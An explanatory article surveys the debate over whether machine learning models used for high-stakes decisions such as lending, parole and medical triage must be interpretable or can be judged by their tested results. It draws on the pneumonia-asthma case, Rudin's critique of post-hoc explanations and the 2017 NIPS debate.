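# Interpretability requirements and performance improvement in machine learning

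## What the dispute is about

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow how a model arrives at its output. Lenders use models to score applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use them to judge how ill a patient is likely to become. Many models that predict well are too complicated for anyone to follow, and researchers disagree about whether such models should be used for these decisions. Some want an interpretability requirement, a legal or professional rule that a model may be used only if people can understand it or its decisions. Others would judge a model by its tested results, and add that doctors and loan officers cannot reliably explain their own decisions either.

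### Training, testing and what a test can miss

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan can train a model on its records of past borrowers, which pair facts about each borrower (income, debts, missed payments) with whether they repaid. The training program starts with arbitrary values for the model's internal numbers, called parameters, and adjusts them step by step until the model's predictions are close to the known outcomes, so nobody at the bank has to write down what makes a borrower creditworthy. In symbols, the program looks for parameters θ that make the average penalty over n borrowers, (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), small, where xᵢ is what the bank knew about borrower i, yᵢ is whether that borrower repaid, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, and L is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the outcome.

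A model can do well on its training records just by memorising them, so the bank holds back some records, usually a random share, as a test set and scores the finished model on those. Suppose the test set contains 2,000 loans, and that 1,400 of the borrowers repaid and 600 defaulted. Suppose also that the model would have turned down 140 of those who repaid and approved 100 of those who defaulted. An error is an output that differs from the outcome the model should predict, so this model makes 240 errors, an error rate of 12%.

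The 12% figure does not show who bears the errors. If the 1,400 good borrowers come in equal numbers from two districts, one model might wrongly turn down 70 people in each, while another turns down 35 in one and 105 in the other. Their error rates are identical, but the second model refuses 5% of creditworthy people in one district and 15% in the other. Bias means this kind of systematic disadvantage to a group, and the share of creditworthy applicants refused is only one way to measure it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton used courts' risk scores to make the general point that conventional measures such as accuracy offer little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race.

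A good test score can also mislead because the test set is drawn at random from the same records as the training set, and so shares their peculiarities. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and those it is used on. The bank, for example, knows the outcomes only for people to whom it lent, but will use the model on everyone who applies. Applicants also change their behavior in response to the model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a few facts about the borrower, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Lipton notes that borrowers can still improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit now and then while spending no more than before. This raises their score without making them more able to repay, so a model's readability doesn't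 by itself prevent the problem.

Acting on a model's predictions can destroy the pattern behind them. One hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had been treating them more aggressively, so using that rating to reduce their care would remove the reason for their low risk. A pattern that predicts correctly in the available data but not in use is called a shortcut. Lipton argues that people demand interpretability because test sets don't fully measure the real-world consequences of a model's mistakes. If they captured everything that mattered, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust without anyone needing to examine how it works.

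### One loan application, three ways

Imagine an applicant who has missed one payment in the past two years, owes 34% of a year's income and has held a bank account for a decade. The bank might use this rule:

1. Three or more missed payments in the past two years: refuse.
2. Otherwise, debts above 45% of yearly income: refuse.
3. Otherwise, no account older than one year: refuse.
4. Otherwise, at least one missed payment and debts above 30% of yearly income: refuse.
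5. Otherwise: approve.

Line 4 produces a refusal. The applicant can check this, see that paying the debts down to 30% would change the answer, and dispute the missed payment if the bank has recorded it wrongly. The rule is an interpretable model, meaning one built under constraints that let people follow how it reaches its output. Such a rule can still come from data, because a program can search the bank's records for the most accurate rule of no more than five lines.

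Now suppose the bank uses a neural network instead. The network takes in 200 facts about the applicant. Each of 500 units multiplies every fact by its own weight for that fact, adds up the results and passes on the sum if it is positive. A second layer of 500 units does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a last unit turns the results into a probability of default, say 0.31. The bank refuses anyone above 0.25. A network of this size has about 350,000 weights. The bank could print them all, but nobody could tell from the printout why this applicant came out at 0.31. The network is therefore a black box, meaning a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because it is secret. The five-line rule would also be a black box to the applicant if the bank kept it secret.

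The bank might keep the network and attach an explanation. A separate program makes several thousand slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the network, fits a short weighted sum to the scores and reports the largest weights. The applicant gets a letter that gives debts of 34% of income as the main reason. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterward.

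The letter reads much like line 4 of the rule, but line 4 is the calculation that led to the refusal, and the letter is only another program's estimate of the network's calculation. The network may have combined forty small effects that the letter omits. The letter's account also need not hold for an applicant with slightly different figures. Lipton similarly warns that changing one pixel of an image may greatly change its saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect a network's output.

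Researchers call an explanation faithful if it is true to the model's behaviour. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a field divided over how to ensure this. One side holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the other holds that black boxes can be too. Both sides warn against explanations that are convincing but false. Inconsistent vocabulary makes the division harder to see. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Cynthia Rudin and colleagues complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretable models, and the reverse, and that even specialists struggle to follow the literature. Some researchers also analyse a network's internal computation directly. Their work may be more faithful than other explanations of black boxes, but it too starts from a model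 that was not designed to be explained.

### The debate of December 2017

The two camps debated in public on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at a symposium on interpretable machine learning held during NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading conference in the field. The motion was, in substance, that interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Rich Caruana, who had led the pneumonia study, argued for it, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued against it. The official listing, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn [sic], Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), also includes Patrice Simard but does not show which side each speaker took. Caruana and Simard were two of the five organisers named in the symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

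A data scientist who attended the event links to a video of it in the blog post *My NIPS write up*. The written record is thin, and much of it is second-hand: a running summary on Twitter, remarks by people who watched the video, and attendees' impressions. By these accounts, LeCun argued that testing is what ultimately matters, as with medicines that doctors prescribed long before anyone knew how they worked. Caruana answered that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can read the model, and offered the pneumonia case as proof. LeCun conceded only that testing needs care. Krakovna, who gave a talk at the symposium, recalled in *Deep Safety* (2018) a debate on whether "we even need interpretability", held "in a somewhat sloppy but entertaining way".

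Both men have stated their positions more directly elsewhere. The following year, Caruana wrote in the abstract of his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* that in fields such as healthcare, people need to be able to understand, validate and edit a model before they can trust it. LeCun said in a conversation quoted in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* that "Testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is".

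### Two questions that the debate ran together

An interpretability requirement is a rule about which models people may use. The case for one depends on whether it removes bias or error, and the obvious reason for doubt is that human explanations fail too. A separate question is whether engineers can improve a black box without knowing how its predecessor failed. That question concerns how engineers work rather than what the law should allow.

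The abstract for the NIPS symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* had already made both arguments. It said that safe self-driving cars would require methods of understanding rare but serious mistakes, which is an argument about what to allow on the road. It also said that knowing why a model predicts well would help people design more successful models. This second claim is about engineering, and it could be false even if the claim about cars were true.

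The same shift occurs on LeCun's side. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* places LeCun among those who accept that machines will always make some mistakes and who would study trends in their decisions to rebuild the machines. This proposal addresses how to improve models, but not what a bank owes an applicant it has turned down.

The bank can improve its model by retraining on errors, which means using the record of which cases the model got wrong without asking why. It would gather the 240 loans that the model misjudged, add more cases like them to the training records and train again. Alternatively, it can attempt a diagnosis, which means finding the cause of a failure in the data, the objective or the model's internal computation. It might find that a lender in one district reports repayments three months late, so that people there appear to have missed payments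 they had made. The bank could discover this without examining the network's weights, so an engineer can insist on diagnosis without insisting on interpretable models.

At the same conference, another speaker compared machine learning to alchemy. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that understanding is good, but that in the history of technology working artifacts have almost always come before the theory of them. That dispute was about theories of learning methods, not about reading any one model, but his reply suggests that he expects progress without waiting for explanations. By contrast, *My NIPS write up* concluded from that week that much better results were unlikely unless researchers came to understand the methods they already had.

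Whether interpretability requirements help and whether engineers can improve models without diagnosing their failures are separate questions, though it is natural to believe in both requirements and diagnosis or to doubt both. A financial regulator could answer yes to both questions, holding that readable scorecards reduce wrongful refusals because applicants can spot and contest false entries, and that engineers make neural networks better every year by retraining on errors. An engineer could answer no to both. The engineer could think a requirement achieves little, because a five-line rule derived from skewed records is as skewed as a network trained on them, and loan officers' reasons never put an end to discrimination. But the engineer could also think diagnosis is necessary, because a team that never finds out why its last model failed will sooner or later release the same fault again.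 Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, likewise separates the doubt that anyone can interpret large networks from the doubt that interpretability leads to better ones, and replies to each.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Another reason the camps misunderstand each other is that "interpretability" refers to several properties. Lipton divides them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, and divides transparency into three kinds.

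A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from its inputs and parameters to its output in a reasonable time. The five-line loan rule easily meets this standard, but a 5,000-line rule would not, and it might be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton therefore denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear models are interpretable merely because of their type.

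Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. Even a weight that seems to meet this standard, such as the one on missed payments in a credit scorecard, depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people are more likely to get vaccinated and the model has no measure of frailty, the vaccine can appear to raise the risk of flu.

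Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a single solution, even with unseen data. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. Ten years later, the field still lacks an agreed foundation. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) proposes a general theory of interpretability, arguing that the field has not had one.

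People have none of the three kinds of transparency. No one can step through the workings of a loan officer's brain, and the officer's stated reasons are a post-hoc explanation, since the process that produces a decision may be distinct from the one that produces an account of it. Critics of interpretability requirements therefore argue that society already trusts people it cannot interpret and has no reason to ask more of machines.

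In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the 2017 symposium, Lipton (2017) answered that it goes too far to deny that people can explain themselves. Every speaker there could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California, and nearly everyone who denies that people can do this still asks others for their reasons. Such explanations draw on knowledge of how the world works. A loan officer knows that people who lose their jobs fall behind on payments, while a scorecard has a weight for missed payments and nothing about jobs. So a linear model is interpretable in that it is simple, but it doesn't explain the events it predicts. Lipton finds that nearly the reverse is true of human decision-makers.

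Stated reasons therefore count as an explanation for a listener who wants to know how a decision relates to facts about the world, but not for one who wants to know the mechanism behind it. A loan officer can react to an applicant's accent and then sincerely cite the applicant's debts as the reason. Language models can now discuss jobs and debts fluently too, and the same doubt applies to the reasons they give. Much depends on how a legislature words its requirement. A law that required simulatability would allow the five-line rule but exclude the neural network, and it would also exclude the loan officer if it applied to people. A law that required only stated reasons would allow all three.

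## The case for requiring interpretable models

The strictest interpretability requirement applies to the model itself, so neither a loan officer's stated reasons nor a letter about a neural network would satisfy it. Its best-known advocates are Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research. They point out that a model relying on a shortcut can still do well on its test set. Experts can often recognise a shortcut on sight, but only if they can read the model. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) says he would not use a model until experts could understand and edit it, even if it had been trained on a million patients' records and had an excellent test score.

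### The pneumonia case

Caruana's main evidence is the pneumonia project, in which researchers in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s tried to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The data, described in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The records contained 46 facts about each patient, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and laboratory results, and whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% did. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules, for example that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk.

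The rule learner also found that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they would have admitted these patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma also probably watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The care they received worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. Sending them home because of the rule would therefore have put them in danger.

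The neural network was the team's most accurate model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The network scored 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The team still judged the network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but it gave asthma a single negative weight, which the researchers could change to zero or a positive number.

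The researchers also knew of ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. But they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on the same records. A generalized additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values it reads off the curves. Their version also has terms for some pairs of inputs:

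g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p that the patient dies, and g converts it to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). β₀ is the baseline, fⱼ is the curve for input j, and fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of inputs, which a reader can view as a heat map. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds 1 or slightly more. If every other term is zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has log odds of about −0.85, or a 30% risk.

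This model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and anyone who looked at its asthma term could see that it lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also suggests adding an input closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the asthma term would probably raise the predicted risk. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because the model could still learn part of the pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

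Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective in the new model, and Caruana adds heart disease in his talk. He and his colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the 1990s team never discussed them. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would still want a model that includes these patterns, because the insurer needs to know who will survive given the treatment patients actually receive.

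### What the case proves

Caruana stresses that the fault was in the data. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the additive model all reproduced it despite being readable, but people could notice it by reading them.

The researchers had recognised the general danger without reading any model. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned that all their patients had been in hospital, so training a model on such records means assuming that patients who did well in hospital would do as well at home. They planned to check this against records that included people treated at home. But only the asthma rule identified a specific group of patients. It is much easier for a doctor to act on a warning that a model underestimates the risk from asthma than on a general caution about the sample.

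Better data and a better objective can also reduce the problem. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, again including Caruana, used records of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. They trained models to predict deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. If an asthma patient survived respiratory failure in intensive care, that would count as a good outcome in the old data but a bad one in the new. Their best model was a neural network, and they concluded that it is important to seek the highest possible predictive performance.

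Even so, doctors had decided who went to hospital, so good treatment could hide some of the risk. To remove that effect entirely, researchers would have to send randomly chosen asthma patients home, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. This is the strongest part of his case, because relying on testing requires a test set that exposes the shortcut, and no one could ethically assemble a perfect one here.

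The case is weaker evidence about the neural network, because the published accounts infer what the network had learned from what the rule learner found. Caruana and colleagues write that the network had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, though Caruana wrote "probably" in his slides. The team could have checked by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in some patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The network had only 46 inputs, so they could have tested every one this way. Such tests may miss faults that appear only when several inputs combine, but they might well have caught the asthma and chest pain patterns.

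A readable model can still be hard to understand. The rule learner's models in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, so a doctor could read any one rule but could hardly follow the whole model. In the additive model, the risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and the second may be an artifact, but the curve alone does not show whether either explanation is right. They also warn readers not to interpret the curves as causal effects.

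The pneumonia case is therefore good evidence for training a readable model on the same data and showing it to experts. It is less clear that the hospital must then use the readable model. Caruana goes further because a more accurate network may have learned dangerous patterns that the readable model missed. The later findings on chest pain and heart disease make this plausible, since one readable model revealed patterns that another had missed.

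### Why Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations

A hospital or bank could try to get both performance and interpretability by keeping its black box and attaching an explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this makes matters worse. Suppose the explanation comes from a simpler model. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, the black box would be unnecessary. Otherwise, some of the explanations are false. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and a person who receives one usually can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

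Using a second model to explain a neural network's decisions makes faults hard to trace. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans and a second model to produce the reasons given in its refusal letters. If a letter gives an absurd reason, the network may have learned something absurd, or the second model may have misdescribed a sound network, so the bank has to troubleshoot both. If the bank instead decided on loans with a five-line rule that people could read directly, an absurd line would certainly be a fault in the rule itself.

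An explanation can also match a model's predictions without giving the model's actual reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cited race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, although the model never uses race. She also shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because a saliency map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them.

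Rudin's dilemma works best against explanations that try to imitate the whole black box. The bank's letter is meant to describe only how the network treats applicants very similar to this one. Even a perfectly accurate letter would not make the network unnecessary, because the bank would still need it for everyone else. The other half of her argument still applies, because the applicant cannot check that the letter is accurate.

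Some defenders of black boxes propose a different kind of letter, which tells the applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their debts had been $1,000 lower. The bank can verify this by running the altered application through the network. Rudin replies that several changes would usually have led to approval, and that the most useful one to report is the one the applicant would find easiest. The bank rarely knows which change that is, because some applicants could save money more easily than find a better-paid job and others could not.

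Rudin sees some use in post-hoc methods, though she would call their results summaries or trends instead of explanations. She discusses a network for reading chest x-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images taken with a portable machine, and accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this shortcut. Such methods can therefore reveal some faults, even if no one should rely on them to justify a decision to the person it affects.

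### The rules Rudin proposes

Some read European data protection law as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Rudin objects that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. She proposes two alternatives for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would forbid organisations to use a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability, and sellers would have to try interpretable methods.

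Neither rule requires anyone to give up accuracy. Rudin thinks people would rarely need to, at least where the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income, and says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Caruana is less confident, and wrote in the abstract of his 2018 talk that people must often trade accuracy against intelligibility.

The pneumonia network shows how much the stronger rule would depend on the measure of performance. The network had a higher AUC than the interpretable models of its day, so the rule would have allowed the model that Caruana's team considered too dangerous. In the 1997 comparison, each model instead selected a given share of patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those patients died. For shares between 10% and 60%, the models' results were all within 1% of one another. A regulator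 who treated that as equal performance would have banned the network.

### Accuracy over a whole project

Most comparisons of accuracy run several training programs on the same fixed data. Rudin argues that in real projects, by contrast, a team trains a model, studies the results, corrects the data, the objective or the measure of success, and trains again. A team that can read its model will find more to correct, and over several rounds the resulting gains in accuracy can outweigh any small advantage that a black box had at the start.

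Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, cable records going back to the 1890s and reports from a new manhole inspection program. On any fixed version of the data, the results of different training programs differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team fix errors in the dataset and discover false assumptions about how the data arose. Rudin reports that this brought significant improvements. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones with a few meaningful inputs.

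This is one researcher's account of her own project, and no other team tried a black-box model on the same data. The account is good evidence that correcting the data can matter more than the choice of training program. But corrected data would improve a neural network too, so the example is a stronger argument for reading models during development than for using only readable models afterward.

Teams can also make such corrections without reading a model. In the pneumonia project, Ambrosino and colleagues first had the rule learner penalize both kinds of mistake equally. The resulting model classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but only by calling nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 people who died. The researchers then made the penalty for labeling a patient low-risk who later died 30 times the penalty for the opposite mistake. Accuracy fell to 45%, but only 15 of the 1,521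 patients whom this model called low-risk died. By asking what doctors needed, the researchers had arrived at a better measure than accuracy, the death rate among patients called low-risk. The second model met the doctors' standard of about 1%, so it was far more useful despite having half the accuracy.

In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and her co-authors concede that a team may be able to make these corrections without understanding how its model works, but they write that it "might be much more difficult." Their claim is about difficulty, so a team that quickly improved its black boxes by retraining them on errors would be evidence against it.

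### When doctors have to use the model

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) question the assumption, made so far in this argument, that a more accurate model is better for patients if nothing is wrong with it. They are replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate models put patients at risk. They answer that a diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it well. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject a program's advice even after they have seen it perform well. Experts are especially prone to it, as are people who find the program opaque.

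A less accurate system could lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 92% and a readable model in 88%. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases, they will be right 86% of the time overall. If they follow the readable model in a random 90% of cases, they will be right about 87% of the time. The readable model loses this advantage if doctors learn to follow both equally often. Hatherley and colleagues think designers should take doctors' preferences into account even if those preferences are only prejudice, because a system that doctors ignore helps no one.

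They cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate but more readable system, and claim only that this may happen in some cases. Much depends on whether people use readable models better. LeCun could also accept their standard, which is to judge a system by what happens to patients. A hospital could therefore settle the question by testing doctors with each system and comparing the results.

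### Where the advocates would allow black boxes

These writers all accept black boxes for some uses. *Interpretable Machine Learning* exempts low-stakes uses such as advertising. It exempts work that people can check or correct afterward, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a doctor can see whether the outline is right. It also exempts decisions that need only a trivial explanation, such as that a mammogram shows no lesion, if the model is completely reliable. A hospital could establish such reliability only through testing. The survey does not extend this last exemption to self-driving cars, however reliable, because people would need to know the cause of a crash.

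Rudin also accepts that interpretable models cost more to build. Finding the best short rule can be computationally hard, and many organisations have no one trained to do it. She thinks the expense is worthwhile when a flawed model could damage someone's health or take away their freedom. She warns that if lawmakers applied her stronger rule too broadly, companies might stay out of fields where machine learning could do good. Hatherley and colleagues expect that black boxes could substantially benefit medicine, and that their risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them.

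## The case for judging a model by its results

Rudin and her co-authors would let a black box read mammograms if it were completely reliable, which only testing could establish. Yann LeCun would apply the same standard much more widely and let people use any model that had passed good enough tests, even if they didn't understand how it works. On this view, if a model fails in use, its developers should have tested it better.

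### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

LeCun's main comparison in the 2017 debate was with medicine. According to someone who watched the recording, he said that doctors used aspirin without knowing how it worked until about 1970. He also described how researchers test drugs in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many participants die or if the drug is clearly succeeding. Hatherley and colleagues list other examples from this side of the debate, including lithium, which doctors have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression, though nobody is sure how either works.

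A doctor who prescribes lithium needs to know whether patients do better with it than similar patients do without it. Knowing the mechanism would help predict this, but a trial measures it directly. If researchers assign the drug at random, the two groups will on average be alike in age, severity of illness and everything else that matters, including things nobody recorded. If the treated group then does better by more than luck would explain, the drug caused the difference.

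Alex John London, the philosopher who called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect that large doses of vitamins would prevent cancer, but they stopped one trial early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more lung cancer.

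Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, reads London's position as a demand for consistency. Evidence-based medicine, the dominant view of how doctors should weigh evidence, ranks randomized trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom, and gives little weight to laboratory findings about mechanisms. A hospital that accepts this ranking for drugs needs a reason to reverse it for software.

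London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case. The network correctly predicted who would die under ordinary care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, whom to send home. He would therefore restrict each model to the decisions researchers have tested it for.

### Hinton's surgeon

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, asked Twitter users to imagine a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who can explain how they work and cures 80%. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. A ban would mean 100 fewer cures for every 1,000 patients who would have chosen the AI.

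Hinton also doubts that human experts can explain as much as people suppose. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a 2 on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a 2. Naming its features doesn't answer the question, because he can show other 2s that have none of them. He says radiologists likewise reach conclusions without knowing exactly how.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo questions the percentages. Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, replies that the choice depends on where the success rates come from, since the most difficult cases may go to the human. Invented figures show how much this could matter:

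| | Easy cases cured | Hard cases cured | All cases cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 846 of 900 (94%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Human surgeon | 480 of 500 (96%) | 320 of 500 (64%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Here the human surgeon is better at both kinds of case and has a lower overall success rate only because half of their patients are hard cases. Assigning patients to surgeons at random would remove the problem. Mayo adds that a human who meets an anomalous case can abandon the formula and avert disaster, and that people and machines now perform well together.

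Rudin rejects the choice between accuracy and interpretability. In a statement for the US Senate, Rudin wrote that nobody needs to explain a black box if they can construct an interpretable model, and that interpretable models are just as accurate. If so, the patient could have a third surgeon, one that cures 90% of patients and whose workings people can follow, and would have no reason to prefer the black box.

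This doesn't answer Hinton's question, because he allowed only two surgeons. If no one could build the third, Rudin's own stronger rule would permit the black box, since it forbids black boxes only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin and Hinton therefore disagree more about how often an interpretable model can match a black box's accuracy than about what patients should be allowed to choose.

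In a 2019 essay in *Science*, the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm argued that a black box is useful when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when it produces the best results, or when it can inspire and guide human inquiry. The first and third conditions leave room for agreement. Rudin already accepts black boxes for low-stakes uses such as advertising, and a scientist who uses one to find hypotheses will test them separately. The second condition is contested because it would allow Hinton's surgeon. It also depends on someone having measured the results properly.

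### Krishnan's argument

The philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges the demand for interpretability from another direction, by asking what people want it for. The argument in Krishnan (2020), *Against Interpretability*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions, avoiding discrimination or catching errors.
2. They can pursue those ends in ways that do not involve interpreting the model.
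3. Therefore, people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem, and overlook other solutions.

Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature provides it. Pedeferri's (2021) summary quotes her comparison to asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing "how their neurons are firing". Such an account could be true and complete without showing that the answer was good. Krishnan does not claim that her case for abandoning the concept is decisive.

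The second premise holds better for some purposes than for others. The bank in the earlier example can look for bias by comparing how often it refuses creditworthy people in each district. This takes only the model's outputs, and the bank would need the same figures to check a five-line rule. Gulan's interview with Rudin (2026) contains the claim that nobody can properly detect bias unless the model is interpretable. That is too strong for this measure of bias, although the comparison alone would not show the bank why a gap exists.

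Errors are harder to test for, because only cases in which a shortcut fails can expose it. Such cases are sometimes easy to get, for example from another hospital, but the pneumonia researchers could not have ethically collected the ones they needed. Premise 2 therefore holds for errors only when someone can safely collect the right data.

The reason for requiring interpretability that best withstands Krishnan's argument is that people may need to contest a decision. Even without an interpretable model, the bank could show a refused applicant all 200 facts and run the network again after any correction. But an applicant who doesn't know which facts matter has to check every one. In the slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* (2021), Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether someone will reoffend from 137 factors that staff enter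 by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Testing doesn't protect someone in that position, because a program can have an excellent overall record and still receive the wrong facts about one prisoner.

An applicant might instead accept that every entry is correct but object that one of them should not have counted. To make that objection, the applicant has to know what the model relied on, and a post-hoc explanation may not be enough. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current methods of explanation often cannot reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision, guide people's actions or support judgments of blame, and that the law should require explanations only if they can do these things. That leaves the bank to use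 a readable model or have a person decide, and to give someone the authority to reverse the result.

### Robbins on which decisions need reasons

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher of technology Scott Robbins accepts that some decisions need explanations but objects to a general principle that AI must be explicable, meaning able to give people the reasons for its decisions. He points out that society requires people to be able to explain only certain decisions, because of the harm those decisions may do. A principle that covered all AI would rule out many harmless uses of opaque models.

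Robbins is stricter than most advocates of interpretability about loan refusals, though. He thinks banks must explain a refusal so that the applicant can challenge it, and concludes that they should not use machine learning for these decisions at all. Instead, he thinks they should use ordinary programs in which people have written down the considerations.

Robbins bases this conclusion on what he calls the catch. An explanation helps people control a decision only if they can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. To do that, they need to know which considerations are acceptable for that kind of decision. But if they already know, he argues, they can program those considerations directly and don't need machine learning.

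The last step goes too far, because the bank may know that debts and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. For the five-line rule, people could have chosen the permitted facts while a program found the 45% and 30% limits in the bank's records. People can also recognise an unacceptable reason, such as an applicant's race, without listing every acceptable one. Robbins's catch is more serious for a model that finds patterns no one had thought of, because people may not have settled whether those patterns are legitimate reasons.

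### Reliability as a source of justification

The idea behind LeCun's position is known in philosophy as reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain why the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) describes two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert draws on years of experience. Only the expert's belief is justified, though the expert could not describe the mental steps that led to it. A network trained on millions of bird photographs that is nearly always right can justify a belief in the same way.

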